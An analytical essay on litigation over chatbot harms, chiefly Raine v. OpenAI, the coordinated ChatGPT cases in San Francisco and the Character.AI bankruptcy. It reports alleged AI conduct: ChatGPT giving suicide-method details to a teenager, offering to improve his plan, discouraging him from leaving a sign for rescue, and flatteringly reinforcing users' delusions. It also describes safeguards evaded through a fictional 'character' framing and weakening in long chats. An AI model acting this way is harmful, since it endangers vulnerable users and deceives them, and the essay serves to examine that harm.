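Character.AI changed its rules for minors while the suits were pending. It introduced a separate model for users under 18 that limited sensitive content, and it began notifying teenagers when they had spent more than an hour on the app. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chats with its characters from November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. The ban ends the kind of chats that Garcia blamed for her son's death, but only if the company can tell which users are minors.

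Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes newly unredacted passages about 2025 conversations in which characters encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Some of those users were allegedly children. Oberoi tested the app in October 2026 and could not reproduce the behavior.

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but does not specify how much the settlements contributed. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company, so a family that sued only Character.AI today would join the company's other creditors. A state can usually continue to enforce its consumer laws, so Kentucky's case could still lead to a ruling.

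The company then put its assets up for auction. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The assets for sale included users' chat logs. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A Delaware court will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8 to decide whether the sales can go through, Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

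## Raine v. OpenAI: the first suit against OpenAI and the company's defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025 (case CGC-25-628528), four and a half months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. It was the first suit against the company over a suicide, and the later ones draw heavily on it. The November petition's list of five GPT-4o features that allegedly make users dependent comes almost word for word from the Raines' *Complaint* (2025).

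Edelson PC, a Chicago firm, filed the Raines' suit with Tech Justice Law Project, which later left the case. Only Edelson's lawyers appear on the *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025. Marquez-Garrett's firm does not represent the Raines. In November 2025, OpenAI filed its first full answer to a claim of this kind.

### Seven months of chats

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He also asked it about California's driving rules and what to study to become a doctor. Late that fall he asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and his grandmother had died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch."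 A therapist might say the same, but would then try to find out how much danger he was in.

The lawyers allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving Adam details about suicide methods. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from a suicide attempt, and ChatGPT allegedly recognized a medical emergency but continued the conversation. Late that month he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This exchange may be the most damaging in the case because Adam was describing a way to be rescued.

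Five days before his death, he told ChatGPT that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. It replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write a note. Early on April 11, he sent it a photograph of his preparations and explained what they were for. According to his parents, ChatGPT assessed the plan and offered to improve it. It wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it."

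ChatGPT also asked Adam to talk "before you lean into anything final." The family's lawyers omit that line from the opening summary of the *First Amended Complaint* and quote it thirty pages later. OpenAI would certainly show it to a jury, though it is a weak plea compared with the advice ChatGPT had allegedly just given him. Adam's mother found him a few hours after the exchange. His parents learned of the chats when they searched his devices.

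### The counts in the complaint

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his chats and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often.

The ratio sounds worse than it is, for two reasons. ChatGPT usually writes much more than its user, so it will use most words more often. A rate per thousand words would be a fairer comparison, but the lawyers don't give one. ChatGPT's total also includes attempts to help, because the national crisis line has the word "suicide" in its name. But OpenAI counts only a little over 100 referrals to help. If each used the word twice, they would make up about 200 of the 1,275 mentions, and the ratio without them would still be about five to one.

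The count is good evidence that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with a 16-year-old at length. Only the chats themselves can show who raised the subject each time, and whether a given reply pushed Adam toward suicide or away from it.

The lawyers also report that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%, so slightly more than half of the flags were low-confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April.

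The lawyers describe these flags as if OpenAI's system had raised them while Adam was typing. But they filed the first complaint before any discovery, and a user's export normally leaves out safety scores. They may well have run his chats through OpenAI's moderation tool themselves, since the company offers it to outside developers. In that case, the figures would show what OpenAI could have detected. The Raines need the company's internal records to prove what it did detect and whether anybody looked.

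The same tool gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%. His parents can call that a glaring failure in a system that OpenAI claimed was up to 99.8% accurate. OpenAI can reply that automated detection is unreliable, so nobody should assume it knew about every crisis. That reply is less persuasive because the photograph was not the only warning.

ChatGPT's memory had allegedly stored that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline." OpenAI will find these details harder to explain away. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

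### What the amended complaint added

In August the Raines accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market and building it to create dependence. In October they also accused the company of deliberately removing a rule that could have protected Adam. Zane Shamblin's parents later gave the same history of OpenAI's rules, but the Raines' lawyers quote the rules directly.

OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests for "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." The rule seems narrower than the lawyers' description of it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager who writes that life is meaningless isn't asking for such content, though one who asks about methods probably is.

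The Model Spec of May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, told the model to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. It also told the model not to "change or quit the conversation." The revision of February 12, 2025, moved self-harm to a section on risky situations, which told the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm." The lawyers argue that these instructions contradicted the rule against encouraging self-harm, because a model that isn't allowed to leave a conversation about suicide will end up encouraging it.

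They make a better point about another instruction, which allegedly told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. A model that followed it would have had to accept almost any excuse.

The 2024 change took effect before Adam started using ChatGPT, so it could have shaped all his chats. The 2025 revision is less convincing as a cause. His lawyers point out that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. But by their own account ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods in January, and worsening depression could also have produced the rise.

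### Why the rule changes matter for punitive damages

To win punitive damages, the Raines must show that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead, and that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the decision or approved it. They don't have to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to be hurt, because California's definition of malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety.

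Removing an existing safeguard is harder to explain as ordinary carelessness than rushing a launch, because people had to write and approve the new rule. The leading California example of conduct that went beyond carelessness is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), in which an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes.

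The Raines don't yet have evidence equivalent to those crash tests. They allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about suicide and other crises after May 2024. The February 2025 revision will look terrible if discovery confirms this, but otherwise the Raines will lose much of their case for punitive damages.

The Raines have to show what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, and the published test results don't establish that. In August 2025, four months after he died, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's perfect score on single self-harm prompts fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which is a bad result. The Raines also use the figure a little awkwardly. They cite it as proof of a hidden defect, but later dismiss OpenAI's explanation that safeguards wear down in long chats as a distraction from the rule the company removed.

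OpenAI has a plausible innocent reason for the change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of its safety team told The New York Times that the company trained ChatGPT to keep talking and point to helplines because users find it jarring when a conversation about suicide suddenly stops. In response, the Raines' lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT immediately tell the user that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, and send them to someone who can.

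If experts disagree about the best response to a suicidal user, the Raines will struggle to prove conscious disregard by clear and convincing evidence. They would do better to focus on the ban on clarifying questions and on whatever warnings OpenAI's staff gave, because no respectable clinical argument supports accepting a weak excuse from a teenager in crisis.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but argued that "a full reading" of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause it.

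OpenAI's defence is stronger than the early headlines suggested. Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and his parents' own lawyers quote a message in which he says he had been suicidal "since I was like 11." OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him. His parents acknowledge that he got past warnings by giving harmless explanations, such as that he was "building a character." The company also says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release.

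The number of referrals is less impressive when compared with the rest of the record. The Washington Post (2025) counted 74 suicide warnings in the chats. OpenAI's higher figure may include suggestions to confide in someone, which the newspaper may have left out. Even 100 referrals would be little more than one for every four messages that the Raines say the moderation system flagged. A referral also helps much less if the same reply also answers the question. The *Complaint* describes replies in which ChatGPT gave details about a method and sometimes attached a crisis resource.

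OpenAI's claim that cries for help were ignored is harder to assess. It relies on what a depressed boy told ChatGPT about his family, and he had written a few months earlier that he lived for them. His parents can also argue that they might have noticed more if ChatGPT hadn't persuaded him to hide the evidence.

### The terms of use and the misuse defense

OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use. It blames the death on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and they prohibit using the service for suicide or self-harm. Users also agree that they use it at their "sole risk." The terms also forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations," TechCrunch's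 *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports.

This is a weak contract defense. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which established strict product liability in California, the state's supreme court refused to let manufacturers set the limits of their own responsibility for defective products. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and a minor's heirs can cancel them if he dies. OpenAI must also explain why it was charging Adam for a subscription when his account's memory allegedly recorded that he was too young to use the service without permission.

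Misuse is a separate defense under product liability law. California's standard jury instructions make it a complete defense only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and only if it should be considered the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms undercut this defense because they forbid customers to use its product for suicide, which shows that the company foresaw some would try.

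The claim that Adam evaded the safeguards is more serious, but his parents have two good replies. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam got the idea from ChatGPT, which had told him it could discuss suicide for "writing or world-building." The Raines also say that on the last night he told ChatGPT what he meant to do, without pretending it was for a story, and it answered that it understood. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

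Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that OpenAI has also pleaded comparative fault, which could reduce the damages it owes even without a complete victory on this point. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California juries have been able to reduce damages for the injured person's share of the blame even in strict liability cases. The company's answer points to Adam's failure to heed warnings and to the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress." If jurors agreed, they could assign part of the fault to Adam and perhaps part to his parents. This defence is risky for OpenAI because jurors may resent a company that blames bereaved parents.

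### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Judges traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved everyone else of liability. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and took his own life eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, rather than the railroad's negligence, was the legal cause of his death. The rule rested on the idea that a person who chooses to die is responsible for the death, even if someone else set events in motion.

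California has kept part of the rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The appeals court ruled that if a defendant intends to cause serious mental distress, and the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, the family can recover damages even if the person knew what he was doing. In a negligence case, however, the family has to show that the defendant's carelessness led to a mental illness and an impulse to die that the person could not control.

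A second exception covers those with a special duty to keep someone safe. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), a patient died by suicide in a hospital that had admitted him after an earlier attempt. The state's supreme court held that the hospital could be liable, because the suicide was the event it was supposed to guard against.

Neither exception fits the Raines' case easily. Adam discussed his death for months and talked about when to write to his parents, and OpenAI will say that this looks like planning rather than an uncontrollable impulse. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied the California rule to a 14-year-old who killed himself after a school official threatened him with punishment. His family lost because the court found no evidence of such an impulse. The Raines would need psychiatrists to explain why a severely depressed 16-year-old can make plans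 and still not be in control of himself. The hospital exception is also hard to apply because OpenAI never had custody of Adam, and the pastors in *Nally* owed no duty even though they were counseling the young man who died.

The allegation that OpenAI removed its rule on purpose probably doesn't bring the case under the easier test for intentional wrongs. *Tate* concerned people who allegedly meant to cause distress, while the Raines accuse OpenAI of accepting a risk to its users for the sake of engagement. That could justify punitive damages without meeting the *Tate* test.

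The family's best reply starts from the reasoning in *Meier*. An intervening act normally excuses a defendant when nobody could have expected it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognize suicidal users and give them crisis numbers, so the family can argue that suicide was the danger its safeguards were meant to prevent and does not excuse the company. In *Scheffer* and *Corales*, the defendants' involvement had ended before the suicide, whereas ChatGPT was allegedly advising Adam on the night he died. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out liability either, because the law generally holds a defendant responsible for making a vulnerable person's condition worse. *Tate* was not a product case, so the judge will have to decide whether its strict test for negligence applies to the product liability claims.

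I think this argument is good enough to reach a jury, if the transcripts match the complaint. The jury would then have to decide whether Adam would have died anyway. His long history favors OpenAI, but the late March message suggests that he still wanted someone to stop him no more than three weeks before his death, which helps his parents' case.

### The case in December 2026

OpenAI answered the complaint without first getting a ruling on a demurrer, so no judge has decided whether the intervening-cause rule or Section 230, which the company also invoked, defeats the Raines' claims. OpenAI can still raise both defences before trial. The dispute over the sealed transcripts has eased. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family wanted only a selected portion to stay sealed, so the Raines evidently don't think the wider context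 will ruin their case.

Judge Murphy ordered the Raines' suit coordinated with the others in February 2026, over the family's opposition. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the court would soon assign a coordination judge and plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. There appears to be no public trial date for the Raines.

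## From seven lawsuits to 33: the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be brought together. By December 1 there were 33, all before Ethan Schulman, another judge of the San Francisco Superior Court. None has reached a jury. Schulman will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, or leave that question to a jury. The answer will determine how much the families must prove.

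### How the docket grew

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project filed four suits in Los Angeles County (Shamblin, Fox, Madden and Brooks) and three in San Francisco County (Lacey, Enneking and Irwin). On November 14 the lawyers petitioned to have one judge hear all seven, together with Raine. In December the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, assigned a judge to consider the request and set a hearing for January 30, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026).

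More people sued while the petition was pending. In January lawyers notified Murphy of four more cases. One was First County Bank, over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son. The others were DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray, from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, these four and the original eight.

News reports gave three different totals. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives 12, as the order does, but calls them all wrongful death suits, even though Irwin, Madden and Brooks are alive. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13. It appeared on February 2, after the hearing but before the written order, so it probably counts a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton listed on a spreadsheet the petitioners had emailed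 to the court. Murphy left Knowlton's suit out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given the formal notice the rules require.

The last and lowest figure comes from Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026), which reported on March 12 that the Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an "initial batch" of ten cases. The Council acts separately from the judge who hears the petition, and its paperwork may at first have covered only ten of Murphy's twelve.

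At a July 24 hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in San Francisco on October 14, including Habib, and Bernard and Hendrix wrote that Tech Justice Law expected them to join the proceeding. The count of 33 comes from *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an article in The San Francisco Focal, a small local news site.

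The lawyers' prediction has not come true yet. The proceeding gained about nine cases between late July and December, and at that pace it would not reach 50 until the summer of 2027. But the pace could change quickly. The lawyers wrote in their petition that they were looking into dozens of other possible claims, and new suits don't join the proceeding the day they are filed.

### Ceccanti, Irwin, Madden and Brooks

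Four of the November suits are mainly about delusions, and in three of them the user survived.

Joe Ceccanti, of Oregon, died by suicide in August 2025 at 48. The case is named after his wife, Kate Fox, who is the plaintiff. She told The New York Times that he had used ChatGPT for years without trouble until that April, when he became convinced it was sentient. He had a psychotic break in June and was hospitalized twice before his death. Fox's suit is one of the four that rely on California's criminal ban on aiding suicide.

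Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, has unusually good medical evidence. According to his *Amended Complaint*, he is autistic and had no history of psychiatric incidents. He used ChatGPT mostly for work until the spring of 2025, when he began discussing physics with it and came to believe he had worked out how to travel faster than light. ChatGPT told him that his paper "holds up shockingly well." Over two days in May he sent it 1,460 messages, an average of about one every two minutes. A psychiatrist later diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions." His lawyers say he spent 63 days in hospital, though the stays they give dates for add up to at most 57.

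Irwin's worst weeks came after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025. That timing helps all the plaintiffs who need to show that GPT-4o was defective even without that update. OpenAI will probably point to a painful breakup in December 2024 and to a note in ChatGPT's memory, quoted in the complaint, about Irwin inventing things "during deep depression."

Hannah Madden, 32, used ChatGPT at work before she started asking it about spirituality. Her lawyers say it played along in the role of a divine messenger and encouraged her to quit her job. They say she ended up in psychiatric care and heavily in debt. The petition lists wrongful death among the claims of both Madden and Irwin, which must be a mistake, since the same document counts only five cases with a death.

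Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old recruiter from Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi and spent the next three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's encryption. The New York Times found that he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times and that it kept reassuring him. A rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally helped him out of the delusion. The petition lists suicidal thoughts among the harms to the other seven users but not to Brooks, so the long dispute over whether suicide breaks the chain of causation shouldn't affect him. He is more likely to have difficulty with damages, because he has to put a monetary value on three weeks of delusion and what followed.

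### What coordination does

Coordination lets a single judge decide the legal questions the cases share. Without it, OpenAI's staff might have to testify about the launch of GPT-4o in one county after another, and judges might disagree about whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies. The petitioners expected to question 15 experts and 25 other witnesses besides the OpenAI staff. Murphy also designated a single appellate district to review the cases.

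The suits remain separate, even though The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and other headlines call them consolidated. They are also not a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Each family keeps its own lawyers and claim for damages, and has to prove that ChatGPT caused its loss. Schulman can hold separate trials. If Lacey won, Shamblin's parents would still have to win their own case.

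To get a coordinated proceeding, the petitioners had to show that the suits shared important questions of fact or law. They argued that all eight suits concerned one product, one version of it (GPT-4o) and one set of defendants. They listed three differences (five deaths, two minors, and four suits that cite a criminal statute) and wrote that there were no other "appreciable differences."

The precedents made coordination a fairly easy decision, because appeals courts had favored it for suits much less alike than these eight over one chatbot. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), a trial judge had refused to coordinate 600 suits over breast implants because they involved different manufacturers, designs, warnings and injuries. The appeals court disagreed because one judge could organize the preparation for trial better than many and could separate out any case that didn't fit.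 In *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2017), another appeals court took the same view of 460 suits over faulty cars, each with its own repair history.

The argument oversimplifies the evidence, though, because GPT-4o kept changing. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update that made the model more sycophantic, and Irwin became ill after OpenAI withdrew that update. The users' experiences also differed. Amaurie Lacey allegedly got instructions, while Brooks got praise for bad mathematics. A safeguard that ended conversations about suicide might have saved Amaurie but would not have helped Brooks.

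The description also no longer covers the whole proceeding. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in one of the October suits, was using ChatGPT in April 2026, two months after the date OpenAI had set for retiring GPT-4o. MLex now describes the litigation as against OpenAI and Microsoft, whereas the November suits didn't name Microsoft. The cases remain coordinated, but these differences give Schulman more to sort out before he can pick one to represent the rest.

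### Why OpenAI wanted one judge and the Raines didn't

OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition, so it agreed with most of the plaintiffs on this point. It had also asked for a stay (a pause in the litigation), which Murphy's order granted.

OpenAI's reasoning is clearest in a related case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. On March 10, 2026, OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit or put it on hold. The company argued that the suit duplicated the coordinated proceeding, would waste the court's resources and would lead to piecemeal litigation, according to Mealey's, in *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide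 Case* (2026).

Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he had substantial doubt that the state cases would resolve everything in the federal one. For instance, what OpenAI knew about the risk of a user harming other people might differ from what it knew about self-harm. He also wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal judge has to defer to state courts.

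Having a single judge is also a risk for OpenAI, because a ruling against its argument that ChatGPT is a service would apply to every coordinated case.

Only the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, filed an opposition. Both are represented by Edelson PC. Murphy noted the opposition in his order without describing their reasons, but the Raines clearly stood to lose time. They had sued more than two months before anyone else in the group. The petitioners wrote in November that the timing was ideal because OpenAI hadn't answered any of the complaints, but OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint eleven days later, before the hearing. Coordination meant the Raines would have to wait for plaintiffs who had barely started that stage, beginning with a pause of unknown length.

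Control may have mattered too. In a coordinated proceeding, a small group of lawyers approved by the judge makes many of the decisions, and a firm outside that group can lose much of its say over strategy. Edelson advertises that its artificial intelligence suits are not "cookie-cutter cases." Adams's estate had another reason to object, since she was killed by someone else and may never have used ChatGPT.

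In their best answer to these objections, the petitioners told the court that settlements in mass litigation almost always depend on some form of grouping. They are probably right, and a settlement might bring the Raines compensation sooner than a trial and an appeal would. But a group settlement is not very attractive to a family that wants a public verdict.

### What Judge Schulman has decided

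Schulman's main published decision so far is about how the plaintiffs' lawyers are organized. In early August he approved their joint proposal for four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Co-lead counsel normally set the strategy and argue the main motions. Liaison counsel passes information between the court and the other firms, and a steering committee does much of the shared work on documents and witnesses.

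He warned the lawyers that he expected them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and would restructure the team if they didn't. He had reason to warn them, because two sets of plaintiffs had opposed the whole arrangement.

He doesn't appear to have issued a public ruling on whether the complaints are legally sound, on a schedule for discovery, or on test trials. Murphy's stay was to last only until the Judicial Council assigned a trial judge, so it no longer explains the lack of rulings. A slow start is normal in a proceeding of this size. The social media cases in Los Angeles took nearly three years to get from the joint complaint to the first verdict. On the same timetable, a jury would hear the first coordinated ChatGPT case in about 2029, though these cases should move faster because they involve one chatbot company and a few dozen plaintiffs, rather than four companies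 and thousands of plaintiffs.

The choice of a test case could matter nearly as much as the legal rulings. The plaintiffs would presumably like to start with a teenager or with Zane Shamblin, whose last conversation is already public. OpenAI would do better with an adult who had a long psychiatric history and a short chat log. Judges often look for typical cases, because a verdict in an extreme case is a poor guide to what the others are worth.

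### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

The proceeding is officially titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases," but OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out. Strict product liability doesn't apply to services, so a client harmed by a surgeon or an accountant has to prove carelessness.

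Precedent favors OpenAI. Judges have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product." OpenAI's best argument, however, comes from Judge Kuhl's objection that social media apps adapt to each user. ChatGPT adapts far more than Instagram does. It runs on OpenAI's computers, the company keeps changing it, and it writes a new answer for each person. Customers never take possession of anything that could be defective the way a ladder or a car can.

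The families reply that OpenAI made one system and distributed it to hundreds of millions of people, which is what manufacturers do. *The platform is the product*, an essay on SCOCAblog, which covers the California Supreme Court, develops this argument for social media. A service generally involves a direct relationship between a provider and a customer, and nobody mass-produces it. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, leaves room to treat intangible things such as software or electricity as products if companies distribute them like physical goods. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), a California appeals court held that electricity delivered to a home was a product.

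The essay argues that a social media company doesn't give its users an individualized, human service. That reasoning fits ChatGPT less well than it fits Instagram. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT's replies are individualized, but no human writes them, and that probably matters more. A surgeon's patient has to prove carelessness partly because a surgeon exercises judgment in each case. Nobody at OpenAI decided what to tell Amaurie Lacey on June 1. The company made the relevant choices earlier, when it designed the system, and they applied to everyone.

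The petition's claim that the cases involve a single version of ChatGPT also helps the families here, because it answers Kuhl's complaint that there was nothing uniform to judge. That claim is in tension with another of their arguments, which blames ChatGPT's memory for tailoring the chatbot to each victim. They can respond that the memory feature worked the same way for every user, even though its contents differed.

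OpenAI could also argue that the usual tests for a defect don't work for a language model. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers can't say precisely why such a system produces one word rather than another. If nobody programmed a particular reply, it is hard to identify the faulty part or prove that a different design would have prevented the reply. This argument is stronger against the claims about flattery than against the claims about missing safeguards, because a company can end a conversation without understanding why the model wrote what it did.

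Schulman has no binding decision to follow on chatbots, and trial judges have disagreed even about simpler apps. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge agreed with Uber that its app was not a product (Bensinger, 2023, *Tentative Ruling*). A month later a San Diego judge let a similar claim against Uber go ahead (McLaughlin, 2023, *Tentative Ruling*). At the demurrer stage she had to accept the plaintiffs' allegation that the app was a product, so she didn't decide whether it was one, and the plaintiffs could try to prove it later. She also noted that one trial judge's ruling is not precedent for another.

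McLaughlin's approach would suit the families, who would get OpenAI's internal documents before anyone decided the question. The federal judge in the social media cases took a third approach, asking whether each feature resembled a product. That seems the most sensible way to handle ChatGPT, because an age check or an automatic cutoff works much like a machine part, while the wording of a reply is closer to advice or speech. It would probably preserve the families' claims about safeguards but put their claims about tone at risk.

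The answer would affect the claims differently:

| Claim | If ChatGPT is a product | If ChatGPT is a service |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Needs no proof of carelessness | Fails |
| Negligence | Can rest on a manufacturer's duty to its users | Needs another basis for a duty of care |
| Unfair competition | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Wrongful death and survival action | Can rest on a defect alone | Depend mostly on negligence |

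A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help the families most by shifting part of the burden of proof to OpenAI under the risk-benefit test. The families could also argue that California's strict rule on suicide in negligence cases doesn't apply to a claim over a defective product.

If Schulman decided that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still win on negligence, as K.G.M. did against Meta and YouTube. But Kuhl had thrown out the negligence claims that depended on product law, and the petition describes the November suits as making claims of that kind, for negligent design and negligent failure to warn. The lawyers might have to amend the suits to claim ordinary negligence, and judges usually allow such amendments. It would then be harder to argue that a chatbot company owes its users any duty, and OpenAI would cite *Nally*, the case about the pastors.

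### Suits in other courts

Schulman's rulings won't bind the judges in a growing number of cases elsewhere. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that, besides the suit by Soelberg's estate, the federal court in San Francisco had seven suits from families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but didn't tell the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that later suits over the same shooting allege that public relations executives overrode the safety team's advice to report the account, which OpenAI disputes. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it couldn't have known the gunman's plans in a federal case in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Florida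 sued the company in June 2026, and on October 14 so did Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, each in its own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that those eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over false advertising doesn't usually have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death, so the states may get a judgment against OpenAI before any of the families do.

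## Carrier and Habib: two cases filed in 2026

The seven suits filed in November 2025 concern people who used GPT-4o while ChatGPT still offered it to everyone. Kristie Carrier, who sued in San Francisco on June 11, 2026, also blames GPT-4o, but her lawyers have new evidence and put more weight on the updates that followed its launch. Mathias Habib's family sued on October 14. He died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so their case concerns whether the newer models are defective too.

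### Alice Carrier's chats

Kristie Carrier lives in New Brunswick, Canada. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Kristie Carrier's lawyers are Marquez-Garrett and Bergman's firm, Tech Justice Law, and Susman Godfrey, a large Houston trial firm that helped win a $787.5 million settlement from Fox News for the voting machine company Dominion.

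According to Carrier's *Complaint*, Alice was diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. She began using ChatGPT in November 2023 for technical questions. When she asked it in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it told her to talk to someone she trusted, call a crisis line and make a safety plan. Carrier's lawyers concede that it kept replying appropriately throughout 2024. In January 2025 Alice wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, and it encouraged her to seek human connection.

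That concession is awkward because GPT-4o had been Alice's default model since May 2024. By her lawyers' account, the model that OpenAI had allegedly rushed out after a week of testing handled her crises properly for about eight months. This history fits better with their other allegation, that updates in November 2024 and January 2025 made GPT-4o better at mirroring a user's mood and more likely to create dependence. Alice's account is almost a before-and-after test of those updates, but it can't isolate their effect because she was also confiding more in ChatGPT and her relationship was getting worse.

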